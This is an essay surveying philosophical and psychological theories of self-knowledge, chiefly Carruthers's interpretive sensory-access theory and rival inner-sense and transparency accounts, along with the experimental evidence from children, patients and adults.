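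Alex Byrne reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and admired it, but he thought this explanation was hasty. "Access to a perceptual state" could mean access to the fact that I see a tomato, or only to the content of that state, namely that there is a tomato there. The mindreading system clearly has the second kind of access, as do the systems that guide my hand. But a person holding a ripe tomato with her eyes shut can know that it is in front of her, and she would be wrong to conclude that she sees it. Carruthers replies that the content of a visual representation differs from that of a tactile one. This difference may be enough to tell sight from touch, but it does not show that the system we use to read other minds makes the distinction.

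Byrne's distinction also helps Carruthers. Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek argued that the mindreading system must have access to a person's own beliefs. When I work out that a historian knows the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, I rely on my own belief that it was. They said the same system should then be able to detect that I believe it. But to reason about the historian, the system needs only the date of the battle, not the information that I believe the date.

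Byrne then asks why people can't know their beliefs in the way Carruthers says they know their perceptions. To find out whether I believe that whales are mammals, I could ask myself whether they are, and move from "Whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals". Carruthers objects that the first step is either a sentence in inner speech or a silent judgement. If it is inner speech, we are back to people expressing their beliefs. If it is a silent judgement, some inner sense would have to detect it before the person could move to "I believe that whales are mammals".

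Byrne has a good answer to this. If I hear the kettle whistling and conclude that the water is boiling, I reason from a fact about the kettle, and nothing in my head first has to detect that I believe it is whistling. The same should be true when the conclusion is about me.

In the online exchange, Carruthers accepted much of this as an account of what people *say*. Asked whether there are clowns on Jupiter, I consult my memory about Jupiter and answer, "I believe there aren't." In his view, I speak, aloud or silently, and learn what I believe by understanding what I said, rather than first forming a belief about my belief and then reporting it. Dominic Murphy, another commentator, took the role of memory as a sign that self-knowledge involves many systems besides mindreading. Carruthers replied that a report is an action rather than knowledge.

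On this theory, a person's reports about herself can be highly reliable without any self-knowledge behind them. The sentence "I believe it's raining" can come straight from her belief that it's raining, with "I believe" added because of how the question was worded. Accurate self-reports therefore can't by themselves decide between Carruthers and Byrne, who disagree about whether she forms the belief that she believes it's raining before or after she says the sentence. That order is hard to observe.

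Peter Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that Carruthers's architecture doesn't need introspection even for perceptions and images, because the ordinary system for reading other minds could handle those too. Given the route from "There is a smile" to "I am seeing a smile", the two positions may not be far apart, and Carruthers could drop the word "introspection" and keep the rest of his theory.

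### Why the interpretation goes unnoticed

If people always interpret themselves, they should sometimes notice it. Carruthers proposes that they don't because the mindreading system uses a simplified model of minds, on which anyone who thinks she is in a certain mental state is in it, and anyone who thinks she is not in it is not.

The rules are useful for understanding other people. If Tom says he wants to go home, his listener can assume that he thinks he wants to, and conclude directly that he does. Checking each time whether Tom is wrong about his own wishes would take effort and seldom change the conclusion. Carruthers argues on these grounds that a quick and mostly accurate system would contain the rules, though he leaves open whether we are born with them or learn them.

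When people apply the rules to themselves, error seems impossible. Suppose Nadia wonders whether she could be wrong to think she has decided to order a cake. By the first rule, if she thinks she has decided, then she has, so there seems to be nothing to wonder about. She would doubt it only if she had an unusual thought, perhaps about self-deception or an experiment she has read about.

The rules also change how she handles speech. When another person's remark is ambiguous, or when misunderstanding it would have serious consequences, the mindreading system can prompt her to slow down and consider what the speaker meant. With her own inner speech, the system works as if it already had access to the speaker's mind, so it accepts the first interpretation. Carruthers adds that the first interpretation is usually right. If Nadia says to herself "I need to go to the bank" while thinking about money,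 her concept of a financial bank is already active, so she won't hear the sentence as about a river.

Gopnik explained the feeling of directness by comparing self-knowledge to a chess master's perception of the board. The comparison accounts for the speed of self-knowledge, but chess masters know that they can misjudge a position. Carruthers's rules explain why people find it hard to see how they could be wrong about their own minds at all.

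He thinks this conviction is universal. He looked at major figures in Western philosophy and consulted experts on ancient Chinese and Indian philosophy, and found that all these philosophers held some version of it. Many cultures have had sceptics who doubted our knowledge of the physical world, but he found none who doubted our knowledge of our own thoughts. This is suggestive, but his survey covers only philosophers and people whom philosophers thought worth preserving, so it may not show what people in general believe.

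Murphy suspects that philosophers invented the conviction. Ordinary people ask each other, "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers takes this as a challenge to the other person's sincerity, meaning "Or are you just saying that?" That reading fits when a guest politely refuses a second helping, but it fits less well when a woman asks her brother whether he really wants to be a lawyer, since she may think he is sincere but mistaken.

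Byrne noticed a different gap. The rules might explain why people think they can't be wrong about their own minds, but Carruthers needs to explain why people believe they know their minds without interpretation. An ordinary person probably has no opinion about whether understanding one's own inner speech counts as interpretation.

The rules, like the chess comparison, can explain a feeling without showing whether people have direct access. Rimkevičius mentions a pilot study by Carruthers and Clark Barrett of how widespread the conviction is, and five follow-up studies that Benjamin Kozuch and Shaun Nichols published in 2011. Even a clear finding that everybody shares the conviction would support the rules more than it would support the rest of the theory.

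### An evolved system instead of a learned theory

Carruthers and Gopnik agree that people learn what they think by interpretation, but disagree about how much of the mind this covers. In the preface to his book, Carruthers calls Gopnik's view "too strong" because she denies that people can introspect either their perceptions or their thoughts. He calls the views of the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner "too weak" because both emphasise interpretation but still accept that people can introspect many kinds of thought.

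Gopnik and Carruthers also disagree about where the ability to read minds comes from. Gopnik holds that children construct a theory of mind and revise it at about four. Carruthers holds that humans evolved a mindreading faculty for dealing with one another, and that their use of it on themselves is a by-product. His theory doesn't depend on exactly how the faculty works, and he can allow that it combines innate knowledge, learning, simulation and perception.

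The difference affects what the experiments with children can show. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers holds that children understand other people's false beliefs by about eighteen months and their own by four, though infants can't be asked about their own mistakes. If infants already have the concept of a false belief, a three-year-old who says she expected a pencil in the Smarties tube must be failing for a reason other than lacking that concept, such as a poor memory or the influence of what she has just seen. Carruthers therefore can't use the evidence Gopnik favours in the way she does, and has to rely much more on evidence from adults.

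Some attempts to replicate the infant experiments have failed or only partly succeeded, as Rimkevičius notes. He also cites a 2017 review by Scott and Baillargeon that found more than thirty published reports of early understanding in children from six to 36 months. Citing the 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, he says that even if all the infant findings proved unreliable, verbal tests would still show that children come to understand their own and other people's false beliefs together, at four. Sobel's later reanalysis, in which the two lines crossed, weakens that argument.

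Carruthers also has a better account than Gopnik of what people interpret. She spoke of a vague inner buzz, but people could hardly use that to distinguish a wish to be in Paris from a belief about a bridge. They can easily do so with a silent sentence such as "I'd love to be in Paris at Christmas." Carruthers warns that such extra evidence about themselves does not always make people more reliable, since some of it may mislead them.

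### Thoughts without words or pictures

The theory faces a serious problem if people can know a thought for which they have no sensory evidence. Russell Hurlburt has collected reports of such thoughts. His volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at unpredictable moments, and they describe what they were experiencing just before it sounded. Some describe a definite thought, such as wondering whether a friend will drive or take the bus, without any words, images or other symbols. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking.

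Carruthers replies that the volunteers probably overlook some of the evidence. A word or image may have come just before or just after the moment they describe. It may have been faint or fragmentary, or the beep may have made them forget it. He also points out that the reports are inconsistent. Some people never describe unsymbolised thinking, others do so rarely, and some withdraw the description when the interviewer questions them further.

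The point about inconsistency is the weakest of these. People differ widely in how vividly they picture things, but nobody concludes from this that those who report vivid pictures are mistaken. The point about forgetting is reasonable, but it could explain away nearly any report of a wordless thought.

Rey raises a related objection based on what he calls meditative cases. Someone lying awake with her eyes closed has no behaviour or surroundings to interpret. On the interpretive theory, she should be less reliable about her own thoughts than about those of a friend across the table, but she seems not to be. Carruthers replies that we have no evidence of great reliability in such cases, because people forget most of their passing thoughts and nobody can check them. He also compares her to someone on the telephone, who has only a friend's voice to go on but can still tell at once that the friend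 is hopeful or doubtful.

Rimkevičius derives a prediction from Rey's argument. If people lying still have to rely on awareness of thoughts without sensory signs, they should report such awareness more often than usual. In a pilot study, Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experience of people resting in a brain scanner and found plenty of images and other sensory experience. An earlier case study of an expert meditator found his experience more sensory than most people's. Rimkevičius warns that both samples were tiny.

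Marta Jorba's *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* revives the objection with a puzzle. If I already know what I think, I gain nothing by telling it to myself, and if I don't know, I can hardly intend to tell it. Jorba notes that Carruthers can avoid the puzzle by saying that I don't know my thought beforehand and that the silent sentence is my evidence for it. But she thinks this leaves out visual thinking, unsymbolised thinking, and people who report little or no inner speech, whom Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan studied in 2024.

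Two of Jorba's three examples are weak evidence against ISA, since the mindreading system can also interpret pictures and feelings, and a person with no inner voice may have plenty of both. The third, unsymbolised thinking, is a real difficulty, and Jorba offers an attractive account of it. She suggests that a person can have a wordless thought, know what it is, and still learn something by putting it into words, much as someone who feels an emotion learns something by naming it. She allows that in other cases there is no thought until the words come. If she is right, Carruthers correctly describes only some of our thinking.

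Inner speech may also vary more than either side assumes. Gregory argues in *Signed Inner Speech* that what is true of the inner speech people seem to hear may not be true of sign language users' silent signing. ISA could explain silent signing as an image of moving hands, but a theory that depends so heavily on inner speech should be tested on silent signing too.

### Whether inner speech needs interpreting

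When Nadia says "I'll order the cake tomorrow" to herself, it is natural to think she knows what she means because she is the one saying it. Wilkinson (2021) uses this idea to object to the theory, arguing that inner speech is a form of speech and therefore an action, and that it gives us self-knowledge because we knowingly do it, not because we perceive and interpret it.

This seems right about the act of speaking. But an actress who is silently running through her lines also knows that she is saying "I have decided to leave you", though she hasn't decided to leave anybody. To learn her attitude from the words, she has to know whether she is rehearsing or means what she says. Wilkinson could reply that the actress knows this too, because it is part of what she knowingly does. She would then know her own intention directly, which Carruthers denies. Both he and his opponents need an independent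 reason for their view of whether people know their intentions directly.

Jordi Fernández asked how inner speech could justify a belief about oneself. To conclude from the silent words "Fees should not rise" that I believe fees should not rise, I would have to know that I generally believe what I silently say. It seems I could have learned this only by checking my inner speech against beliefs I knew about in some other way. Carruthers answers that nobody makes such a check to understand a friend. On his account, the mindreading system attributes an attitude, and the result counts as knowledge if the process is generally reliable. Philosophers who think knowledge requires reasons the person could give will not accept this, but they face the same problem in explaining how we know what a friend thinks.

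Fernández gave a harder example. I know that I don't believe the number of stars is even, and that I don't believe it is odd. I have presumably said neither to myself, so there seems to be nothing for me to interpret. A defender of ISA could say that the question produces some evidence. I try to answer, nothing comes, and I think "No idea". That may be enough, although the theory then has to assume that the mindreading system can detect the absence of an answer.

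Rey's best example concerns attitudes rather than contents. He lies awake and an image of an argument with a neighbour comes to him. He could resent what she said, feel guilty or ashamed of what he said, or be annoyed with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. The image would be the same in every case, but he knows which attitude he has. Rey thinks this is because the mind attaches internal tags to its own states, and a person can detect these tags.

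Carruthers replies that each emotion has its own slight effects on the face and posture, which a person can feel. He also suggests that concepts such as "wrong" or "threatening" may come attached to the image, as the concept of a car comes attached to the sight of one. He says recognising the emotion would then be "almost as trivially easy" as recognising that one is picturing a car.

I think this second suggestion is risky for Carruthers. The more meaning an image already carries when it reaches the mindreading system, the less the system has to interpret. If a person learns how she feels from a concept attached to an image, that concept is not so different from one of Rey's tags. Carruthers's concepts are still about the world ("that was wrong"), whereas Rey's tags are about the mind ("this is resentment"). But shame and guilt can both involve the thought that what I did was wrong, so a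 person would need more than that concept to tell them apart.

The commentator Fuller objected to the claim that one system interprets both our own minds and other people's. He argued that the two processes differ if people can slow down and reconsider another person's words but never their own. People also sometimes mistake who is speaking. I may hear a voice complain of hunger and wrongly think it is my friend's, but I don't notice a belief about being hungry and then discover that it was someone else's.

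Carruthers says that a system counts as one system because of its subject matter. For example, animals estimate numbers of things from sights, sounds and movements, but we don't suppose that they have three number senses. As examples of people mistaking who is thinking, he cites people with schizophrenia who take their own inner speech for someone else's. A man who thinks that Oprah is telling him to kill his mother is right that someone is urging it but wrong about who. This answers the claim that such errors never happen, although the man is mistaken about who is speaking, and not obviously about whose belief it is.

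Joëlle Proust offered experimental evidence that we judge our own minds differently from other people's. When people study pairs of words at their own pace, they correctly judge that they are less likely to remember the pairs they had to study for longer. People who watch someone else study tend to assume that longer study means better memory. Proust concludes that the learners use feelings of effort, which a system separate from mindreading handles. Carruthers replies that the learners' mindreading systems have had years to learn from their own cases what such feelings predict, while the watchers have to rely on a common but false theory. He adds that a feeling of difficulty can make people change how they are working without thinking about their own minds. His explanation is possible, but it requires what he considers a single system to follow opposite rules for self and other.

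### A patient whose hands tell different stories

Uwe Peters drew attention to a patient with two unusual conditions. In the first, anarchic hand syndrome, the left hand makes purposeful but inappropriate movements that the patient denies intending. In the second, utilisation behaviour, the right hand also makes inappropriate movements, such as using objects for no reason, but the patient claims to intend them.

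Peters argues that ISA can't explain the combination, as Rimkevičius sets it out. If the patient's mindreading system works, it should attribute an intention to the left hand's movements, just as it would if the patient saw somebody else reach for a cup. If it doesn't work, it shouldn't interpret the right hand's movements correctly. If the fault instead lies in a mechanism that compares the movements the brain expects with those that occur, Peters asks why it affects only one hand, and why the patient doesn't also disown thoughts, as some people with schizophrenia do.

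Rimkevičius admits that the case is difficult, but replies that it is equally difficult for anyone who believes in a separate introspective mechanism. They must explain how the patient knows about the right hand if that mechanism is broken, and, if mindreading has taken over for the right hand, why it hasn't done so for the left. He adds that nobody should conclude much from one patient.

That reply keeps the case from supporting ISA's rivals but doesn't explain the case. A defender of ISA might do better to argue that the mindreading system uses the feeling of controlling a movement as evidence, and that this feeling is missing for the left hand only. The patient would then be interpreting correctly from incomplete evidence. Each half of the brain mostly controls the opposite hand, so a one-sided fault is not far-fetched, but someone would have to show that this patient has one.

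### What would count against the theory

ISA's defenders have so many replies available that it is fair to ask whether anything could refute the theory. Rimkevičius lists six predictions from Carruthers's book and suggests that the main rival theories arguably predict the opposite of each. The right-hand column below lists the opposite of each prediction.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
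|---|---|
| People attribute an attitude to themselves only when they have a sensory cue | Dependable knowledge of a thought with no words, image or feeling |
| Children become able to attribute a state to themselves and to others together | Children who master one long before the other |
| Damage to one ability damages the other, and both use the same brain regions | A patient who has lost one and kept the other |
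| Without training, people monitor their attitudes rather poorly and control them only indirectly | Reliable monitoring or direct control in untrained people |
| Cues that mislead people about others also mislead them about themselves | People who resist such cues in their own case |
| An animal can attribute a given state to both itself and others, or to neither | An animal that can do only one |

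So the theory is testable on paper. How its defenders react when a test goes badly matters as much, and here the record is mixed. In 2016 and 2017, two research teams reported that great apes respond appropriately to another individual's false belief. There is no evidence that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius treats this as perhaps the most significant new challenge to ISA. His answer is that the essential prediction is only that self-knowledge did not evolve *before* mindreading, since an existing faculty might take time to acquire a new use. He also says that the predictions about animals deserve less weight than those about humans. Both points are sensible, but the prediction that survives is weaker than the one in the table. (It is also possible that nobody has found a fair way to ask an ape about its own mistakes.)

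The fourth prediction is only loosely supported. Rimkevičius cites eleven studies in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone with their thoughts. Most disliked it, and some gave themselves mild electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. This may show that people have trouble directing their thoughts, but a person can know exactly what she is thinking and still be bored by it. Carruthers connects control with self-knowledge by arguing that direct self-knowledge would most likely have evolved to improve self-control. If we have little direct control, that is a reason to doubt that such knowledge evolved, but not a strong one, since it might have been useful for something else, such as telling other people what one wants.

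Carruthers added to the theory in *The Centered Mind* (2015), where he argues that working memory, and with it conscious thought, depends on the senses, partly because sensory areas of the brain are active when people hold information in mind. Wayne Wu objects that those areas might help to cause the thinking without carrying it out, whereas ISA requires that they carry it out.

In 2018 Carruthers proposed that curiosity is an attitude with a question as its content, such as "Where is the food?" On this view, a monkey looking for a hint, or a toddler who turns to her mother for an answer, can be motivated by the question without thinking about her own ignorance. If that is right, small children's early questions are weaker evidence of access to their own minds than they seem. The proposal also removes a possible counterexample to the interpretive sensory-access theory, and Rimkevičius acknowledges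 that much of the reply to the evidence from infants and animals depends on it.

In his exchange with Rey, Carruthers compared the internal tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden, which disappear whenever someone looks for them. Whenever people make mistakes about themselves in an experiment, Rey says they weren't attending to their tags. The complaint is fair, but Carruthers's fleeting images, which people have forgotten by the time they report a wordless thought, are hard to find for much the same reason. He can say in his defence that everybody agrees mental images exist.

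Carruthers's better argument is that ISA predicts when people will make mistakes about their own minds. They should make them when they get the kind of cue that would mislead them about somebody else's mind, and otherwise be right. Rey answers that inattention would produce the same pattern, because misleading cues are also distracting. An experimenter could test between these explanations by urging people to attend closely to their thoughts while keeping the misleading cue. If Rey is right, people should then make fewer mistakes.

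## Theories that give self-knowledge its own route

On Carruthers's theory, there is no direct link from a belief to the knowledge that one has it. Other philosophers think there is one, and that it could be very simple. Suppose Mara believes that the scissors are in the left-hand drawer. Nichols and Stich propose that her mind copies this belief, puts "I believe that" in front of the copy, and stores the result as a new belief. She then knows what she believes without watching herself walk to the drawer or hearing the words "left-hand one" in her head. Goldman thinks her mind recognises the belief by some property of the belief itself. Gordon and Byrne think she can learn what she believes just by considering where the scissors are.

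### The monitoring mechanism

Nichols and Stich describe the mind as having a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". The boxes stand for functions rather than places in the brain. A representation is in Mara's Belief Box if it does what beliefs do, such as leading her to the left-hand drawer when she wants the scissors.

They then add a monitoring mechanism. It copies a representation from the Belief Box, such as "the scissors are in the left-hand drawer", embeds the copy in the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. It handles desires in much the same way, with a frame for wanting, and also puts the result in the Belief Box, because Mara's knowledge that she wants the scissors is a belief.

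None of this requires information about what beliefs are or how they affect behaviour. A computer could easily do something similar with the contents of its memory, and Nichols and Stich consider this simplicity a major advantage over theories that need a mechanism nobody knows how to build.

The mechanism could break down, leaving Mara with her belief about the scissors but no direct way of knowing that she had it. It could also put a copy of a hope in the frame "I believe that ___", and she would then mistake the hope for a belief. Her theory of mind can also produce thoughts of this form, and these may contradict the mechanism's output. Nichols and Stich leave open which she would then act on or report.

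They are less confident about perception. A woman who looks into a quarry comes to believe that there are rocks below, and she can also come to believe that she sees rocks. A mechanism that produced the second belief would have to start from a visual experience, which may not be something a sentence can express. They suggest that one or more separate mechanisms do this, but admit they can't say how.

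### Detecting a state and reasoning about it

The monitoring mechanism is meant to explain how people detect their own mental states, not how they reason about them. Suppose Mara detects that she wants ice cream and that she thinks the corner shop is the nearest place to get it. To predict that she will go there, or to say what she would want if she thought the shop was shut, she has to reason about these states. Nichols and Stich hold that she does this with the same theory of mind she would use to predict what Tom will do.

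On the monitoring theory, then, self-knowledge and knowledge of others are symmetrical for reasoning about mental states but not for detecting them. When people explain their own behaviour wrongly, the theory treats this as a mistake in reasoning, which is not evidence against the monitoring mechanism. It treats three-year-olds who can't say how they found out what is in a drawer the same way. "How do you know?" asks for the cause of a belief, which takes reasoning to answer, so both the monitoring theory and theory-theory predict that children will find the question equally hard about themselves and about others.

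Nichols and Stich think the mechanism is innate and works well before the theory of mind is complete. A small child may therefore have thoughts of the form "I believe that p" but be able to do very little with them, because she can't yet work out what follows from believing something. Some philosophers would say that she doesn't yet have the concept of belief, and Nichols and Stich are willing to call her early concept "bel" instead.

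The self question about the crayon box concerns a past belief, so on their definition it doesn't test detecting. They suppose that the girl's mechanism first produced "I believe that there are crayons in the box", and that she stored this as a memory. But her immature theory of mind tends to attribute to people whatever she now believes, so it produces "I believed that there were candles in the box". This conflicts with the memory and usually overrides it.

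They anticipate the objection that they assume the memory is weak only to save their theory. In reply, they cite an experiment by German and Leslie in which a child hid a biscuit, someone moved it while the child was behind a screen, and the child then looked for it in the wrong place. Some children watched a video of themselves doing this, and others watched another child in the same situation. The experimenters asked where the child in the video had thought the biscuit was. Children who watched themselves were much more likely to attribute a false belief.

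A faulty theory of mind can't explain this difference by itself, because a child would apply the same theory to both videos. The children must have had extra information in their own case. It may have been the mechanism's stored output, but it could equally have been a memory of picturing the biscuit in its hiding place, which is the kind of evidence Carruthers's theory allows.

### Where children seem to know themselves better

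Gopnik and Meltzoff argued for theory-theory from the ages at which children come to understand different mental states. On their account, children understand pretence, imagination and simple perception before three, desire between three and four, and false beliefs and the sources of beliefs after four. They claimed that children come to understand each state in themselves and in others at about the same age.

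Nichols and Stich accept some of these parallels but deny that they favour either theory. For example, when a card has a rabbit on one side and a turtle on the other, children of two and a half who see the turtle can tell that a person facing the other side sees the rabbit. Neither theory explains why children understand this so early about other people.

The parallel for desire depends on two very different tasks. In one, experimenters asked children before snack time whether they were hungry, let them eat, and then asked whether they had been hungry before eating. Between 30% and 40% of the three-year-olds who had been hungry said they had not. In the other, children saw a woman look disgusted after tasting a biscuit and had to say whether she thought it was "yummy". Nichols and Stich suggest it would be fairer to ask a child who has just eaten whether another child who is starting a snack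 is hungry.

They also list tasks on which they think self-knowledge and knowledge of others come apart.

| What three-year-olds had to report | About themselves | About someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person knows what is in a box, after looking or not looking | Did quite well | Did significantly worse |
| What the person pretended or imagined | Almost all right about pretence, over 80% right about imagining | 90% wrong about television characters pretending that a bench was an aeroplane |
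| How a drawing of a turtle looked from the other side of a table | 75% right about how they had seen it before changing seats | 33% to 50% right |

Nichols and Stich concede that the two pretence tasks do not match closely. A more serious problem is that the children's answers about their own pretending, imagining and seeing were all about the past. If a wrong answer about a past belief doesn't test detection, it is hard to see why a right answer about a past pretence should. They could reply that a child can remember a pretence correctly only if she detected it at the time. But then they would be counting successes as evidence for the mechanism without ever counting failures as evidence against it.

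Only the question about the box concerns the child's present state. The experimenters used almost the same words for both versions ("Do you know what is in the box or do you not know that?"), so wording can't explain the result. However, a child can answer about herself by seeing whether anything comes to mind when she tries to think what is in the box, whereas to answer about another child she has to understand that people who look in a box learn what it contains.

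Theory-theorists can also explain some of these differences, because a child may have more evidence about herself than about others. Carruthers argues that data from childhood don't help us choose between his account and its rivals, and these tasks support that claim. They give some reason to doubt that children are equally accurate about themselves and others, but they don't show what causes any difference.

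### How to tell a belief from a desire

In *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, Roche treats both the monitoring mechanism and Goldman's account as versions of the inner sense theory. On this theory, people detect their own mental states by a special method that resembles perception. Goldman's account explains more fully how the mind tells one kind of state from another.

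Goldman's first account of self-knowledge, in the early 1990s, was that people recognise their mental states by how those states feel. This is plausible for headaches and itches. He tentatively extended it to propositional attitudes, because being surprised or disappointed does seem to feel like something.

Nichols and Stich distinguish two versions of this proposal. In the weaker version, people can tell from the feeling only what kind of mental state they are in. Mara would know that she had a belief, but the proposal wouldn't explain how she knows that the belief is about scissors. In the stronger version, people can also tell the state's content from the feeling. This would require a different feeling for everything a person can believe, but believing that 17 is a prime number feels no different from believing that 19 is.

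Goldman defended the stronger version with an example. If I hear Brown say "I'm off to the bank", I may wonder whether he is going fishing or depositing money, but I never have to wonder when I say it myself. Nichols and Stich replied that this shows only that people have some way of knowing what they mean, and a mechanism that copies the content of a thought would provide one.

By 2006 Goldman had given up the appeal to feelings. On his later account, as Roche describes it, a single mechanism copies the content of a mental state and recognises what kind of state it is from its neural properties. The mechanism then puts the copy in the frame for that kind of state, so that Mara believes that she believes the scissors are in the drawer. If it misreads the neural properties, she will be right about the content but wrong about the attitude, and think that she hopes the scissors are there.

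It isn't obvious what neural property would allow a mechanism to distinguish beliefs from desires. Tom can believe that it will be sunny tomorrow and also want it to be. The two states have the same content but differ in what they do, since the belief leads him to leave his umbrella at home and the desire leads him to check the forecast hopefully. But a mechanism that inspects a state at one moment can't observe everything the state would do in other circumstances.

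Inner sense needs a detectable property that nearly all beliefs have and nearly all other mental states lack. A spectator at a football match can use the colour of a goalkeeper's shirt in this way, picking him out while he is standing still, even though what makes him the goalkeeper is what the rules allow him to do. Nobody has yet found such a property for beliefs. There is some reason to expect one, because a person's brain must treat beliefs and desires differently for them to have different effects. But different beliefs may produce those effects in different ways and have no single detectable property in common.

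The monitoring mechanism has the same problem. Roche points out that it can't select the right frame by detecting which box a state came from, since the boxes are only a way of talking about what states do. Nichols and Stich allow that there may be a separate mechanism for each kind of state. A mechanism that handled only beliefs would never have to select a frame, but something would still have to ensure that only beliefs reached it.

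### Answering by looking at the world

Gordon's account avoids this problem because it doesn't require Mara to inspect a mental state. When someone asks her "Do you believe that the scissors are in the drawer?", she asks herself whether the scissors are in the drawer. If her answer is yes, she says "I believe they are." She answers a question about her mind by answering one about the world, a procedure Gordon calls an ascent routine. The philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed a similar idea in 1982.

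In this procedure, a person who is asked about a belief answers the corresponding question about the world and puts "I believe" in front of the answer. Nichols and Stich agree that children and adults often treat questions about belief this way, and that "I believe that p" is often just a cautious way of saying "p".

Byrne's version, the transparency method, is reasoning that ends in a belief about oneself. He states it as the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p." The rule seems terrible at first, because the scissors' being in the drawer is no evidence that Mara believes they are there. Plenty of things are in drawers without her knowing.

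The transparency method works because Mara can use it only when she takes the scissors to be in the drawer, and taking them to be there is the same as believing they are. Even if Tom has moved them, she will correctly conclude that she believes they are in the drawer. She can't safely infer in the same way that Tom believes it, because he may well not share her belief. The method therefore gives her both peculiar and privileged access to her beliefs, although she uses it by thinking about scissors.

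The method can go wrong if what a person concludes on reflection differs from what she believes the rest of the time. A nervous traveller may consider the statistics, conclude that flying is safe, and say that she believes it. If she then drives for two days to avoid a short flight, her report is at least doubtful. The method can also change the state it is supposed to reveal. Someone who has never wondered whether Peru is larger than Egypt may form a view only when asked, so her answer is no evidence of what she believed a minute earlier.

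Past beliefs are harder still. If the girl with the crayon box tries to find out what she used to think by asking what is in the box, she will answer "candles". Many three-year-olds make this error, perhaps because they apply a method for present beliefs to a question about past ones. If they also imagine being their friend without setting aside what they have just seen, they will give the same wrong answer about the friend. This would explain both errors without assuming they have a faulty theory of mind, but it doesn't fit every experiment, because three-year-olds often name the earlier contents correctly when their earlier belief was true.

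An adult needs more than this method to report her past beliefs. She might remember what she believed, or imagine the closed box and ask herself what is in it.

The method faces a different problem with desires. Nichols and Stich take an objection from Goldman, who asks how someone could find out whether she hopes that her team won yesterday. "Did the team win?" is clearly the wrong question, since she can hope so without knowing the score. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* develops the point with a person who might hope, despair or predict that the Yankees will win. The content is the same in each case, so repeating it doesn't reveal which attitude she has or how intense it is.

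A defender could propose a different question for each kind of attitude. To find out whether he wants cake, Tom might ask whether it would be good to have some. This often works, but he can think the cake would be bad for him and want it anyway, or think that going to the dentist would be good and not want to. Intentions are easier, because he can often answer "What are you going to do?" by deciding what to do. But no question about the world seems to help him answer "What are you thinking about?" or "How did you work that out?", and Nichols and Stich regard these as central cases of self-knowledge.

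The method works better for degrees of confidence, at least about things like tomorrow's weather. If Mara thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, she can say that she is fairly confident it will rain. But suppose someone asks how sure she is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It either is or it isn't, so there is no similar chance on which to base her answer. She could ask how strongly her evidence supports it, but she may have forgotten where she learned it and still feel quite sure. To report how sure she is, she seems to need some access to her own state.

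### Which symmetries each theory accepts

Some entries in this table are implications of these philosophers' theories rather than their own statements, because none of them set out to answer these four questions about symmetry.

| Theory | Same concepts? | Same process? | Same kinds of evidence? | Equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanism | Yes, once the theory of mind has developed | For reasoning, not for detecting | For reasoning, not for detecting | No, at least for current states |
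| Goldman's inner sense | Yes | No, although simulating others uses inner sense as one step | No | No |
| Gordon's ascent routine | Yes, in people who understand what "believe" means | Largely | In part | No, because one can imagine another person's situation wrongly |
| Byrne's transparency method | Yes | No | No | No |

Gordon accepts more similarity than the other three between how we know our own minds and how we know other minds. On his account, I use the same routine for Smith's beliefs as for my own, except that I pretend to be Smith while I answer the question about the world. This routine requires neither a shared theory nor any interpretation of behaviour, so evidence that people use similar processes for themselves and others does not necessarily support theory-theory or Carruthers.

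### Mixed views

Roche reports that Goldman, Nichols and Stich all hold a mixed view, which Goldman called the dual method theory. On this view, people sometimes detect their own mental states directly and sometimes work them out by interpretation, as they do with other people's. Supporters have good reason to include interpretation, because in some experiments people sincerely report intentions or judgements that they very probably never had but that would make sense of their behaviour. A mechanism that only copied existing states would not produce such reports.

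Gordon and Byrne also have reason to accept that some self-knowledge comes from interpretation. Mara can't learn whether she is a jealous person by looking at the world, and doing so is a poor way to find out why she quarrelled with Tom last week.

The mixed view makes many of the same predictions as Carruthers's theory, including that people are usually right about their own minds and that they make mistakes when the available cues are misleading. Carruthers can claim that his theory is simpler, since it explains all this without a second method. Simplicity would count for little, though, if there were evidence that people have the second method.

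In 2010, Mark Engelbert and Carruthers argued that if inner sense has separate parts for different kinds of state, damage should sometimes destroy one part and spare the others. Some people should then be able to report their beliefs but not their desires, or what they see but not what they hear. They concluded that there seem to be no such people, and counted this against inner sense.

Roche replies that such people would be very hard to notice. A man who could no longer detect his desires could still work them out from his behaviour and circumstances, just as he works out other people's. He would usually be right. When he was wrong, others would seldom contradict him about his own mind, and some of his mistaken beliefs would become true, as Nadia's about ordering a cake might. He might not feel that he was guessing, since people who unwittingly invent explanations of their behaviour don't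 seem to.

This reply assumes that, without inner sense, he could still interpret people. Goldman's theory makes that doubtful, because on his view people understand others partly by simulation. Suppose I see a man run out of a restaurant and guess that he believes someone is towing his car and wants to stop them. I imagine having that belief and desire, let my mind reach a decision, and use inner sense to detect that the decision is to run. Since this matches what he did, I accept the guess. But Roche points out that I needed a way to make a sensible guess before I simulated anything, and a person without inner sense could still rely on that.

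Roche's reply defends inner sense against Engelbert and Carruthers, but it also weakens one of the main arguments for inner sense, that people can report their thoughts accurately while sitting quietly. If people can interpret themselves well enough to hide the loss of inner sense, their ordinary accuracy is poor evidence that they have it. If they can't, someone whose inner sense is damaged should make noticeable mistakes when she sits quietly and tries to say what she is thinking. Roche does expect some loss of accuracy, but thinks it would be too subtle to establish easily. He is therefore suspicious of Nichols and Stich's claim that damage to inner sense causes the dramatic symptoms of some people with schizophrenia.

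A better test might compare a healthy person with an observer who has the same cues. The experimenter would record what the person sees and does, ask her to describe any words, images and feelings she notices, and give all of this to the observer. If she still knew much more than the observer about what she was thinking, that would favour the mixed view. Carruthers could answer that she had left out some of her cues, so the test would be convincing only if her advantage remained after she had described them thoroughly. The test would also need an independent check on what she was thinking, such as the steps required to solve a particular problem.

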